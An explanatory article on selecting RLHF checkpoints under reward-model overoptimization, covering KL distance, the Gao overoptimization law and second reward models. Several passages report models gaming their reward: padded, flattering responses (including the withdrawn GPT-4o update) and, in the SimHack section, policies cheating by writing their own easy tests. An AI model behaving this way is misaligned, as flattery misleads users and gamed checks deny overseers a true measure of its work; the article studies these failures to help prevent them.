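# Choosing an RLHF checkpoint when the proxy reward keeps rising

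## Why the training reward cannot choose the checkpoint

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the stages that follow a language model's initial training on large amounts of text. It trains the model to write responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and an algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score well with the second model.

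A training run consists of hundreds or thousands of small updates, and engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals. Someone then has to choose which checkpoint to keep. Choosing the one with the highest reward, which is usually the last or close to it, is often a mistake because the reward tends to keep rising after the responses have begun to get worse.

### The training loop

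*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the standard RLHF procedure. Contractors first wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, and it produces the reference model, which is the starting point for later training. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses per prompt, for prompts drawn from a set of about 33,000. Each pair of responses within a ranking counted as one comparison.

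The comparisons train the reward model. This is typically a language model with a new final layer, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. The link between numbers and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It makes the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depend only on the difference between their scores:

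P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. For each comparison in the data, the training loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is about 0.05 if the reward model scores the chosen response 3 points higher and about 3.05 if it scores it 3 points lower. Training lowers the average loss over all comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. No score marks a response as good enough, and scores have no upper limit.

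In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. At each step, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update to the policy's weights makes responses that scored better than expected more likely and those that scored worse less likely. Algorithms of this kind are called policy-gradient methods, and they differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an additional network to predict it, and also removes the incentive to change the probability of any token (a word or piece of a word) too much on one batch of data. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) doesn't use the additional network. Instead, it samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If four responses score 1, 2, 2 and 3, the update makes the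 last more likely and the first less likely, and it would be the same if they had scored 11, 12, 12 and 13.

Most RLHF runs also include a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The quantity to maximize is then

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y a response, π the policy, π₀ the reference model and β a number that sets the strength of the penalty. The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL distance:

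KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over responses y that the policy writes, of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)

To estimate it, one samples responses from the policy, runs both models over them, adds up the log-probability that each model gives to the tokens, and subtracts. Suppose the policy writes a certain response with probability 1 in 1,000 and the reference model would have written it with probability 1 in 100,000. That response contributes log 100, about 4.6. A KL distance of zero means that the two models write the same responses equally often, and at 0.1 a reader could hardly tell them apart from a single response. At 10, a typical response from the policy is some 22,000 times likelier under the policy than under the reference model, so the policy is writing things that the reference model would almost never have written. (The word "distance" is loose, since swapping the two models changes the value.)

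### Why the score keeps rising

The reward model's score is a proxy reward: it stands in for human judgment, which is too slow and expensive to collect at every step. The gold reward is the standard that the proxy approximates, which in practice means ratings by people. Experimenters who cannot afford enough ratings often use a larger reward model instead, as in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Overoptimization is the stage of a run in which the proxy reward rises while the gold reward falls.

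The proxy reward is expected to rise, because every update optimizes for it and the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) observes that optimizing a fixed reward model almost always improves the score from that same model. Training also has no natural stopping point, because the updates depend only on which responses score higher than others, and as long as some do, the policy can be pushed further toward them. A KL penalty can slow or stop the rise, but it does not make the proxy reward fall when quality starts to fall.

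*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) argues that the gold reward stops following the proxy reward because of the data used to train the reward model. In the standard recipe, all the comparisons are between responses from the reference model. No reward model can match human judgment everywhere, and one fitted to these comparisons can have large errors on the kinds of response that the reference model seldom writes. The policy writes more and more of these responses as training goes on. More data of the same sort may not fix this. Unlimited comparisons would give the best available reward model for the reference model's responses, but this is generally not the best one for the current policy's responses. The two are guaranteed to be the same only at the first update.

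*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy case in which a model has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time, and their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 60% true quality and 40% some irrelevant feature. If only the third answer has that feature, at a value of 1, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the reward model ranks the two common answers correctly but overrates the rare one. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1, so lowering β means optimizing harder.

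| β | Share of third answer | KL distance | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 2% | 0 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.10 | 9% | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.03 | 53% | 1.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 3.05 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Quality improves at first because most of the early gain comes from replacing the second answer with the first. Once the second answer has almost disappeared, the model can score higher only by giving the third more often, and the proxy column does not show this change.

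Real runs behave similarly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) optimized policies to varying degrees against one reward model and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a GRPO run on legal reasoning in which the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 0.500 to 0.333. That is a difference of only 14 questions out of 84. But on a larger test of 320 questions, given before and after the full run of 476 steps, 141 went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, which leaves little doubt that accuracy fell.

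In the legal run, accuracy was already falling at the earliest checkpoints, with no peak first, so quality does not always rise before it falls as it does in the toy example. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general point that a reward model's errors do damage when they favor the kinds of response that optimization selects. If the model overrates every response by the same amount, it still ranks them perfectly, and choosing responses by its score is harmless. Depending on the errors, true quality may improve throughout, peak and fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A fixed rule such as "stop two thirds of the way through" therefore cannot work for every run. The training reward can rise in all of these cases, which is another reason to distrust it.

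### Why held-out prompts do not help

In supervised learning, early stopping means setting aside some examples, measuring the loss on them during training, and stopping when that loss begins to rise. This catches overfitting, where the model memorizes its training examples and gets worse on new ones. The equivalent for RLHF would be to set aside some prompts and pick the checkpoint whose responses to them get the highest score from the reward model.

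A held-out example in supervised learning comes with an answer that doesn't depend on the model or the training run, but a response to a held-out prompt in RLHF can only be graded by the reward model. This is the same reward model that the run is optimizing, with the same errors. If it overrates long answers on the training prompts, it overrates them on new prompts too, and a policy that has learned to write long answers will write them everywhere. In the toy example above, the third answer could be a habit that carries over to any prompt. Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of the course that accompanies the book that in overfitting, training and held-out accuracy measure the same task on different data, whereas in overoptimization the policy does get better at earning the reward model's score, even on the validation set, but the score is the wrong thing to measure.

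If the proxy reward rises on the training prompts and stalls on held-out ones, the policy is memorizing prompts. But a reward that keeps rising on held-out prompts is no evidence either way about overoptimization.

In the InstructGPT work, the loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one pass of supervised fine-tuning, but further passes kept improving both reward-model scores and human ratings. The researchers trained for 16 passes and chose the final fine-tuned model by its reward-model score on held-out prompts. The reward model was a better selector than validation loss while training was not optimizing for its score, but it loses that advantage during reinforcement learning, which does optimize for it.

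### What decline looks like in text

Overoptimized responses rarely look broken at first. The most common symptom is padding, which comes from a reward model's bias toward longer text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, people preferred an improved, shorter version of a summary to the original 76.4% of the time, while the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. A modest bias like this is harmless when the reward model only grades summaries, but over thousands of updates the policy will learn to exploit it.

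Formulaic writing is another symptom. Lambert lists stock openings such as "Certainly!", repetition, hedging and constant apology among the signs in early chat models. In the 2020 experiments, the most heavily optimized summaries nearly all follow one template, whatever the post was about. Somebody "stubbornly" does something "despite" a reasonable compromise, there are misspelled complaints about "negatively effecting" something, and the summary ends with a plea for help.

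Flattery is harder to catch because people like it, at least for a while. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised and agreed with almost anything users wrote, and withdrew it three days later. The training included a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI later said the changes had weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it.

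An invented example puts the three symptoms together. The prompt is "Can I freeze cooked rice?"

| Checkpoint | Response | Proxy reward | Human rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Yes. Cool it within an hour, freeze it in portions and use it within a month. Reheat it until it is steaming hot all the way through. | 1.4 | 6 |
| Late | Great question! It's wonderful that you're thinking so carefully about food safety. Freezing cooked rice can be an excellent option for many people, although results may vary with your individual needs. With a little planning, you can enjoy delicious rice whenever you like. I hope this helps! | 3.1 | 3 |

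The late response is longer, compliments the reader and leaves out every fact the reader needed. Its 1.7-point lead corresponds, under the Bradley-Terry formula, to a prediction that 85% of people would prefer it.

### What can choose instead

In 2026 the reward often comes from a language model that grades the response, sometimes against a written rubric, rather than from a reward model of the kind described above. An LLM judge makes different errors, but with a fixed prompt it is still a fixed scorer, and the policy still drifts toward whatever the judge overrates. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds overoptimization in RLHF, in direct preference optimization (which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model), and in sampling many responses and keeping the one that scores best.

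Choosing a checkpoint therefore requires something other than the score that the run is maximizing. The simplest candidate is the KL distance from the reference model, which most training code already records. Other candidates are the score from a second reward model not used in training, the disagreement among several reward models, win rates from LLM judges, and comparisons by human raters. A different approach changes the training to hold each component of the reward at the level where more of it stops being useful. For each option, the questions are how reliably it shows when quality starts to decline and how much it costs.

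## Saving checkpoints and using distance from the starting model

Of these signals, KL distance takes the fewest resources to measure, and the main evidence that it tracks quality comes from Gao and colleagues. They found that, within one training setup, the gold reward follows a simple curve as the policy moves away from the reference model. The curve has a peak, and its shape shows how much gold reward is lost by stopping too early or too late.

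### The curve and its peak

The gold reward came from a reward model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as better. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. Then they trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using PPO without a KL penalty, and recorded both rewards during training. They shifted the scores so that the reference model's average score is zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

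Writing d for the square root of the KL distance, the gold reward in these runs is close to

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are positive numbers fitted to the data. (This β has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty.) The square root is there because KL distance grows roughly with the square of a small change to the policy, so d behaves more like an ordinary distance. A larger α makes the early gains steeper, and a larger β bends the curve down sooner. Gao and colleagues attribute the bend mostly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

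To find the peak, take the derivative, α − β log d − β, and set it to zero:

log d* = α/β − 1

At this distance α − β log d* equals β, so the gold reward at the peak is

R* = βd*

With invented values of α = 0.75 and β = 0.25, log d* is 2, so the peak is at d = 7.4, or a KL distance of about 55, with a gain of 1.85. If α were 10% higher, the peak would be at a KL distance of about 100. Because small errors in the fit move the predicted peak this much, extrapolating from the first part of a run is a poor way to decide when to end it.

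Missing the peak costs less than this might suggest. Stopping at x times d* gives

R(xd*) = xd*(α − β log d* − β log x) = xd*(β − β log x) = R* · x(1 − log x)

The share of the peak gain that one keeps is therefore x(1 − log x), whatever α and β are.

| Distance d, as a multiple of d* | KL distance, as a multiple of its value at the peak | Share of the peak gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 60% |
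| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 98% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.25 | 1.56 | 97% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% |
| 2.72 | 7.39 | 0% |

In the invented example, someone who stops at a KL distance of 55 when the true peak is at 100 still gets 96% of the gain.

Under this law, stopping too early by a given factor loses less of the gain than stopping too late by the same factor. Stopping at half the best distance, d*, loses 15% of the gain, while stopping at twice d* loses 39%. For equal differences in d, the losses are almost the same. Stopping a quarter short of d* loses 3.4%, and stopping a quarter beyond it loses 2.9%. Factors are the better comparison for someone unsure of d*, because an error in α/β multiplies d* by some amount. Stopping early also can't lose more than the whole gain, whereas beyond 2.72 times d* the policy is worse than the starting model and continues to get worse.

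### Where the law fails

The law can't be right near the reference model, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which fixes the slope, but the new formula extrapolated much worse. They also chose the formula for reinforcement learning after seeing the data. They have a stronger test for best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They chose that formula, R(d) = d(α − βd), using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed it for values up to 60,000.

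All the fits come from one set of prompts and one family of models, although the researchers saw similar-looking curves in a second setting. The law also describes averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 sampling selected "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it selected a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34, and at n = 30,000 a pothole, which scored 0.55. The proxy reward rose each time. The gold reward model scored the pothole higher than the sponge, which is the riddle's usual answer, so its scores can also differ from what people want, and the experiment doesn't measure that difference.

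A small KL distance from the reference model doesn't guarantee quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for reward models with heavy-tailed errors, which roughly means that extreme errors are rare but not vanishingly rare. Suppose the reference model writes some worthless response once in 10,000 tries, the reward model mistakenly scores it 1,000, and everything else scores around zero. A policy that writes it once in 1,000 tries gains 0.9 in average reward at a KL distance of only 0.0014.

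This may not be a pressing problem for current reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, whose scores mostly looked light-tailed. When they searched for text with unusually high scores, they found sequences so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 units of KL and raise the average reward by a few hundredths of a point. But they tested only two models, and light-tailed scores are evidence, but not proof, that the errors are light-tailed.

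### Spacing checkpoints by distance

Most training code saves a checkpoint every fixed number of steps. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), for example, saved one every 100 steps in runs of 1,000. Equal spacing is reasonable if the policy moves at a steady pace. In the runs without a KL penalty, KL distance grew roughly with the square of the step count, so d grew at a roughly constant rate. With a penalty, however, the distance levels off and the later checkpoints are nearly duplicates. Changing the learning rate also changes the pace, as does the size of the policy. A 6-billion-parameter policy covered less distance per step than the 1.2-billion-parameter one.

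It is better to save a checkpoint whenever d is 25% above its value at the last save, or equivalently when the KL distance is 56% higher. Thirteen checkpoints then cover KL distances from 1 to about 210. If the law holds, the better of the two checkpoints on either side of the peak has more than 99% of the peak gain. Real runs are rougher than the fitted curve, and Nguyen and colleagues note that even neighboring checkpoints can differ sharply in quality, so a few extra saves around the suspected peak are worth the disk space.

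The distance has to be measured from the model the run started with, but the training log may measure it from a later one. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a method that periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, which resets the logged KL distance to zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in reinforcement learning, warns that such replacements weaken the tie to the original model. It describes runs in which the reward and KL distance keep rising while a held-out evaluation falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. It advises keeping the reference fixed and either strengthening the KL penalty or stopping earlier. Some recent training recipes have no KL penalty, so the code may not load a reference model, but one can still compute the distance afterwards from the saved checkpoints and the original model.

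Fixed KL thresholds are not much use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 3 to 10 as the healthy range, but *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports that the severe decline in the first training round came only beyond about 200. Such numbers are hard to compare, partly because some code reports KL per token and some reports the total for a response. A KL of 0.05 per token is a total of 10 for a 200-token response.

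A threshold can also trigger too soon. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) shows standard RLHF runs in which KL distance overshoots and then comes back down as training converges. When a run crosses the threshold, it's safer to save and score a checkpoint than to end the run. The rate of change in KL distance can be used to catch unstable runs. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) abandons a trial when the relative increase in KL distance exceeds a limit for several steps in a row. But a run can drift slowly into overoptimization without triggering this rule.

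### What to log beside it

The same KL distance can result from quite different changes in the text, so average response length and entropy belong in the log as well. Entropy is the average of −log π(y | x) over the policy's own responses, and it falls as the responses to a prompt become more alike. From the definition of KL distance,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of −log π₀(y | x) − entropy

KL distance can therefore rise because the policy writes text that is improbable under the reference model, or because it keeps writing the same few responses. It also rises with length, since it adds up over the tokens. An invented log shows how the columns work together:

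| Step | KL distance | Tokens per response | KL per token | Entropy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 180 | 0.02 | 1.10 |
| 200 | 16 | 200 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 300 | 36 | 240 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| 400 | 64 | 400 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

KL distance nearly doubles between steps 300 and 400, but KL per token hardly changes, so most of the increase comes from longer responses. Adding the last two columns gives the average of −log π₀ per token, which drops from 1.05 to 0.66. The text at step 400 is therefore more predictable under the reference model, which suggests padding and stock phrases rather than strange output. Someone should read a sample of responses from both checkpoints before the run continues.

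### The KL penalty as a form of early stopping

Gao and colleagues also ran their experiment with KL penalties of different strengths. Stronger penalties made the policy settle closer to the reference model, but they didn't change the gold reward at a given distance. So a run that settles at d = 5 because of the penalty should have about the same gold reward as an unpenalized run stopped at d = 5. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold.

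The researchers warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and later work suggests that it doesn't hold everywhere. Where it does hold, choosing a penalty strength and choosing a checkpoint are the same decision. Saving checkpoints then takes less compute than training with several penalty strengths, because one run provides many distances to choose from.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report an exception in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize posts and plotted the gold reward against the distance from the initial model. Periodically resetting the reference model gave better results than an ordinary KL penalty of any strength. In theory, a run with several resets has the same optimal policy as a run with a single, weaker penalty,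 but weakening the penalty did not reproduce the gain. Two policies at the same distance from the initial model can therefore differ in quality, depending on how they were trained.

In another of their experiments, every run had early stopping based on the win rate during training, so a penalty that only stopped the policy early should have made little difference. With the penalty, the win rate against reference responses rose from 12.8% to 16.9% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, from 21.7% to 27.6% at 1.5 billion and from 44.2% to 52.8% at 3 billion. A language model judged these comparisons, and the researchers tuned the strength of the penalty for each size, but the win rate rose at all three sizes. The penalty seems to have changed the direction in which the policy moved away from the starting model, as well as the distance.

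A KL penalty can also make the policy worse. In an experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a strong penalty lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. Some of the responses that pass an automatic check are correct and others cheat, and the penalty pulls their proportions back toward those of the starting model. This helps only if training would otherwise have made the mix worse, so checkpoints trained with a KL penalty still need scoring.

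### Whether a safe distance carries over to the next run

Finding the peak takes many evaluations, so it would be convenient to reuse its KL distance in later runs. The most encouraging evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model and found that the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for both. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. Two sizes are far too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that a trial run with a small policy could help locate the peak for a larger one.

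The peak's position depends on the reward model. In the same experiments, larger reward models had a lower β but about the same α, and by the formulas above, a lower β makes the peak higher and puts it at a larger KL distance. In the invented example, reducing β from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from a KL distance of 55 to about 245.

More training data for the reward model also led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but the researchers found no simple formula for the effect. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data did not help. The loss on held-out comparisons, which is 0.693 for guessing, was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, but 0.655 after one pass over 8,000.

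Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a formula for the missing relationship. In their model, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL distance. Once K exceeds log M, moving farther brings no benefit, so ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more units of KL. They tested the part about data by training reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter model supplying the gold reward, and the peak gains fitted the square root of log M closely.

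These tests used best-of-n sampling and a method that reweights sampled responses, so the figure of 2.3 should not be used directly in a PPO run. Best-of-n uses very little KL. Its distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only about 10 at n = 60,000. PPO uses far more to achieve the same improvement. For that reason, Gao and colleagues advise against using KL distance to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms, and a safe distance found with one algorithm is a poor guide to the safe distance for another.

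The reward model also changes in iterated RLHF, where engineers collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. Gao and colleagues predicted from their law that splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds would add βd log k to the gold reward. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances covered in each round add up to d.

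Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In the first round, the gold reward turned negative beyond a KL distance of about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at large distances, so a limit of 200 from the first round would have been out of date. The best method trained each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarted the policy from the reference model every round. Improvements were small after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

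Continuing from the previous round's policy, which is closer to what the prediction assumes, worked worst. Those policies had already overoptimized, and the average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This shows that a poorly chosen checkpoint can spoil the next round, but because each round ran for a fixed 6,000 steps, it doesn't show what would happen if each round continued from a well-chosen one.

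The timing of a decline can vary even when the reward is unchanged. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems in which the policy could get full reward by cheating, for example by writing its own easy tests. They define the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the responses cheat. Among runs that started from the same model, the onset varied with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem. More responses per problem tended to make the onset earlier, probably because the policy was more likely to discover a way to cheat by chance.

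Onset also varied between runs of the same recipe. For each of eight recipes, Deng and colleagues predicted the median onset in five runs from the median in five others, with an average error of 23.5%. For one ordering of the problems, the error was 45%. A single earlier run would presumably be a worse guide than five. Deng and colleagues measured onset in training steps and did not check whether hacking begins at a more consistent KL distance. Cheating on tests can also spread abruptly after it first appears, so the gentle slope around the peak in the law above may not apply.

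A distance from an earlier run is most useful for deciding which checkpoints to score first, and only if both runs use the same reward model and algorithm. If the earlier run peaked at a KL distance of 60, a sensible range is 15 to 240, which is half to twice the earlier d. The spacing suggested above gives about six or seven checkpoints in that range. If the best one is at either end, the search should continue beyond that end.

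## Scoring checkpoints with a second reward model

KL distance can narrow the search to half a dozen checkpoints, but ranking them requires another measure, such as a second reward model that never supplies the reward for training. The run pushes the policy toward whatever the reward model it optimizes overrates, and it pushes toward the second model's errors only where the two models share them. The second model's value therefore depends largely on how much its errors differ from the first model's.

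### The procedure

Checkpoints should be scored on several hundred prompts that are set aside before the run starts and never used to train the policy. These prompts should resemble real use as closely as possible. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used both reward-model scores on held-out prompts and the choices of crowdworkers who talked to the models to estimate how much their policies had improved. The scores predicted larger gains than the crowdworkers' choices showed, and a good part of the discrepancy came from the prompts. Other models had written the earlier replies in the held-out conversations, whereas the models being compared wrote all the replies in the crowdworkers' conversations.

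The temperature, system prompt, maximum length and number of responses per prompt (four, say) should be the same for every checkpoint. The length limit should be generous because late checkpoints tend to write more, and a limit that cuts off only their responses will lower their scores for a reason unrelated to quality. The second reward model may also have its own length limit.

The next step is to generate responses from the reference model and every checkpoint, and score them all with both reward models. An ordinary reward model reads each response once, so generating the text usually takes longer than scoring it. The responses are worth keeping because other scorers can use them later.

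### Putting two scores on one scale

Each reward model has its own arbitrary zero and its own spread, so the raw scores can't share a graph. Bai and colleagues dealt with the zero by subtracting each model's average score on several thousand held-out samples. Dividing by a standard deviation deals with the spread as well:

z = (checkpoint's average score − reference model's average score) / s

where s is the standard deviation of that reward model's scores on the reference model's responses. The reference model then gets zero on both scales. A checkpoint at z = 1 has an average score one standard deviation higher.

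Reward models are trained on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, so standard training leaves them free to add a different constant to the scores for each prompt, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*. These constants cancel in the numerator if the prompts are the same throughout, but they inflate s if it is computed over all the responses together. It's safer to compute the variance of the reference model's scores on each prompt, average it over the prompts and take the square root.

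In this invented log, the driver has a reference average of 0.5 and an s of 2, and the second reward model has −3 and 4:

| Step | KL distance | Driver, raw | Second, raw | Driver, z | Second, z | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 4 | 1.7 | −0.8 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 16 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 300 | 36 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 1.70 | 1.20 | 0.50 |
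| 400 | 64 | 4.9 | 1.4 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats the gap between the two curves as a measure of overoptimization. The gap shows how far the driver's score exceeds the second score, but it starts to grow while the responses are still improving. At step 300 the gap is already 0.50, yet the second score is at its highest. Stopping when the gap first appeared would have kept a checkpoint that was worse by both scores.

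Part of the gap may also come from the rescaling. A noisy reward model has a larger s, so the same real improvement moves its z less, and the two curves separate from the first step. The ratio of the second model's z to the driver's is therefore a concern only if it falls. In the table, it falls from 92% at step 100 to 50% at step 400.

One can avoid rescaling by calculating, for each reward model, the share of prompts on which it scores the checkpoint's response above the reference model's. Eisenstein and colleagues report this share alongside the average score. But the share can't go above 100%, so it may hardly change between late checkpoints.

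### Training it on other preference data

The simplest way to get a second reward model is to split the comparison data. Bai and colleagues randomly divided theirs in half and trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on each half. They then trained policies of the same seven sizes against models from the first half (the train models) and scored each policy throughout training with all seven models from the second half (the test models). In one experiment, they trained every policy against the 52-billion-parameter train model, and in another, they trained each policy against the train model of its own size.

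In every case the two scores agreed closely at first, but later the test model gave the lower score. They separated after about 150,000 training samples. Until then, both rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL distance, which typically stayed below 100 in these runs. Bai and colleagues conclude that reward models become easier to exploit at higher scores.

Splitting the data makes the reward model that drives training less accurate, though perhaps not by much. Halving the number of comparisons lowers accuracy by at most about one percentage point, according to the formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness data. Teams with few comparisons stand to lose more accuracy.

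The train and test models' scores may have diverged later than they should have, because Bai and colleagues warn that the two models may fail in the same ways. One reason is that the same pool of crowdworkers labeled both halves of the data, so any consistent bias in their choices is in both. Another is that the two models started from language models with the same pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues think may have led the experiment to understate the problem.

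### Making it larger

A second reward model with more parameters than the one used in training helps catch errors that come from the training model's limited capacity. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, larger test models separated good policies from poor ones more clearly, and policies trained against small reward models eventually scored badly under the 52-billion-parameter model.

Size doesn't help with errors in the labels. Suppose that labelers choose the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time. If Δ is the longer response's lead in score, the average training loss on such pairs is

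−0.6 log σ(Δ) − 0.4 log σ(−Δ)

which is lowest when σ(Δ) = 0.6, or Δ = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Any reward model that can detect length will lower its loss by giving longer responses this lead. A larger model, or one with more labels from the same people, gets closer to 0.41 and not to zero. (The large model that Gao and colleagues used as their gold standard escapes this problem only because it produced the labels itself.)

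Eisenstein and colleagues used small reward models, the drivers, to train policies that summarize Reddit posts. They then scored the policies with a larger reward model fitted to the same preference data. This larger model detected some failures. With 220-million-parameter drivers, the policies' average score fell from −0.40 to −1.78 as the researchers weakened the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01. With 3-billion-parameter drivers, the average score rose from 0.79 to 1.73 over the same range. But when the researchers evaluated policies from the 3-billion-parameter drivers using PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen the preference data, they found more overoptimization, with win rates falling as KL distance grew. The researchers conclude that an evaluator trained on the driver's labels can overestimate the policy.

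### Starting it from other pretraining

The same paper has the best evidence on pretraining. The researchers pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, and judging whether a summary is faithful to its source.

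The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data from their training distribution. At 3 billion parameters, they averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on helpfulness (0.6 points). These accuracies give no sign that it matters which model is used to train the policy and which is used to check it.

The differences appeared once the researchers optimized against one of the models. They used one reward model at a time for best-of-64 sampling and had the others score the chosen summaries too:

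| Size of reward models | A random summary | The chosen one, scored by the model that chose it | Scored by models with the same pretraining | Scored by models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.60 | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| 770 million | 0.79 | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| 3 billion | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

Models that shared the chooser's pretraining also overrated its choices. At 220 million parameters, they showed only 27% of the gap that differently pretrained models showed, and at 3 billion they showed 47%. Increasing model size didn't close the gap either. Measured with the differently pretrained models, about 20% of the chooser's apparent gain was illusory at the smallest size, 26% at the middle size and 24% at the largest. On helpfulness, with 32 samples per prompt, the illusory share was about a fifth at every size.

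Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Every 2,000 steps, the researchers sampled five summaries per post from the policy and measured how well pairs of reward models agreed on the ranking. Agreement fell during training, most steeply with a weak KL penalty, and was substantially lower between models with different pretraining. Two models that agree closely at the start of a run may therefore score the late checkpoints quite differently.

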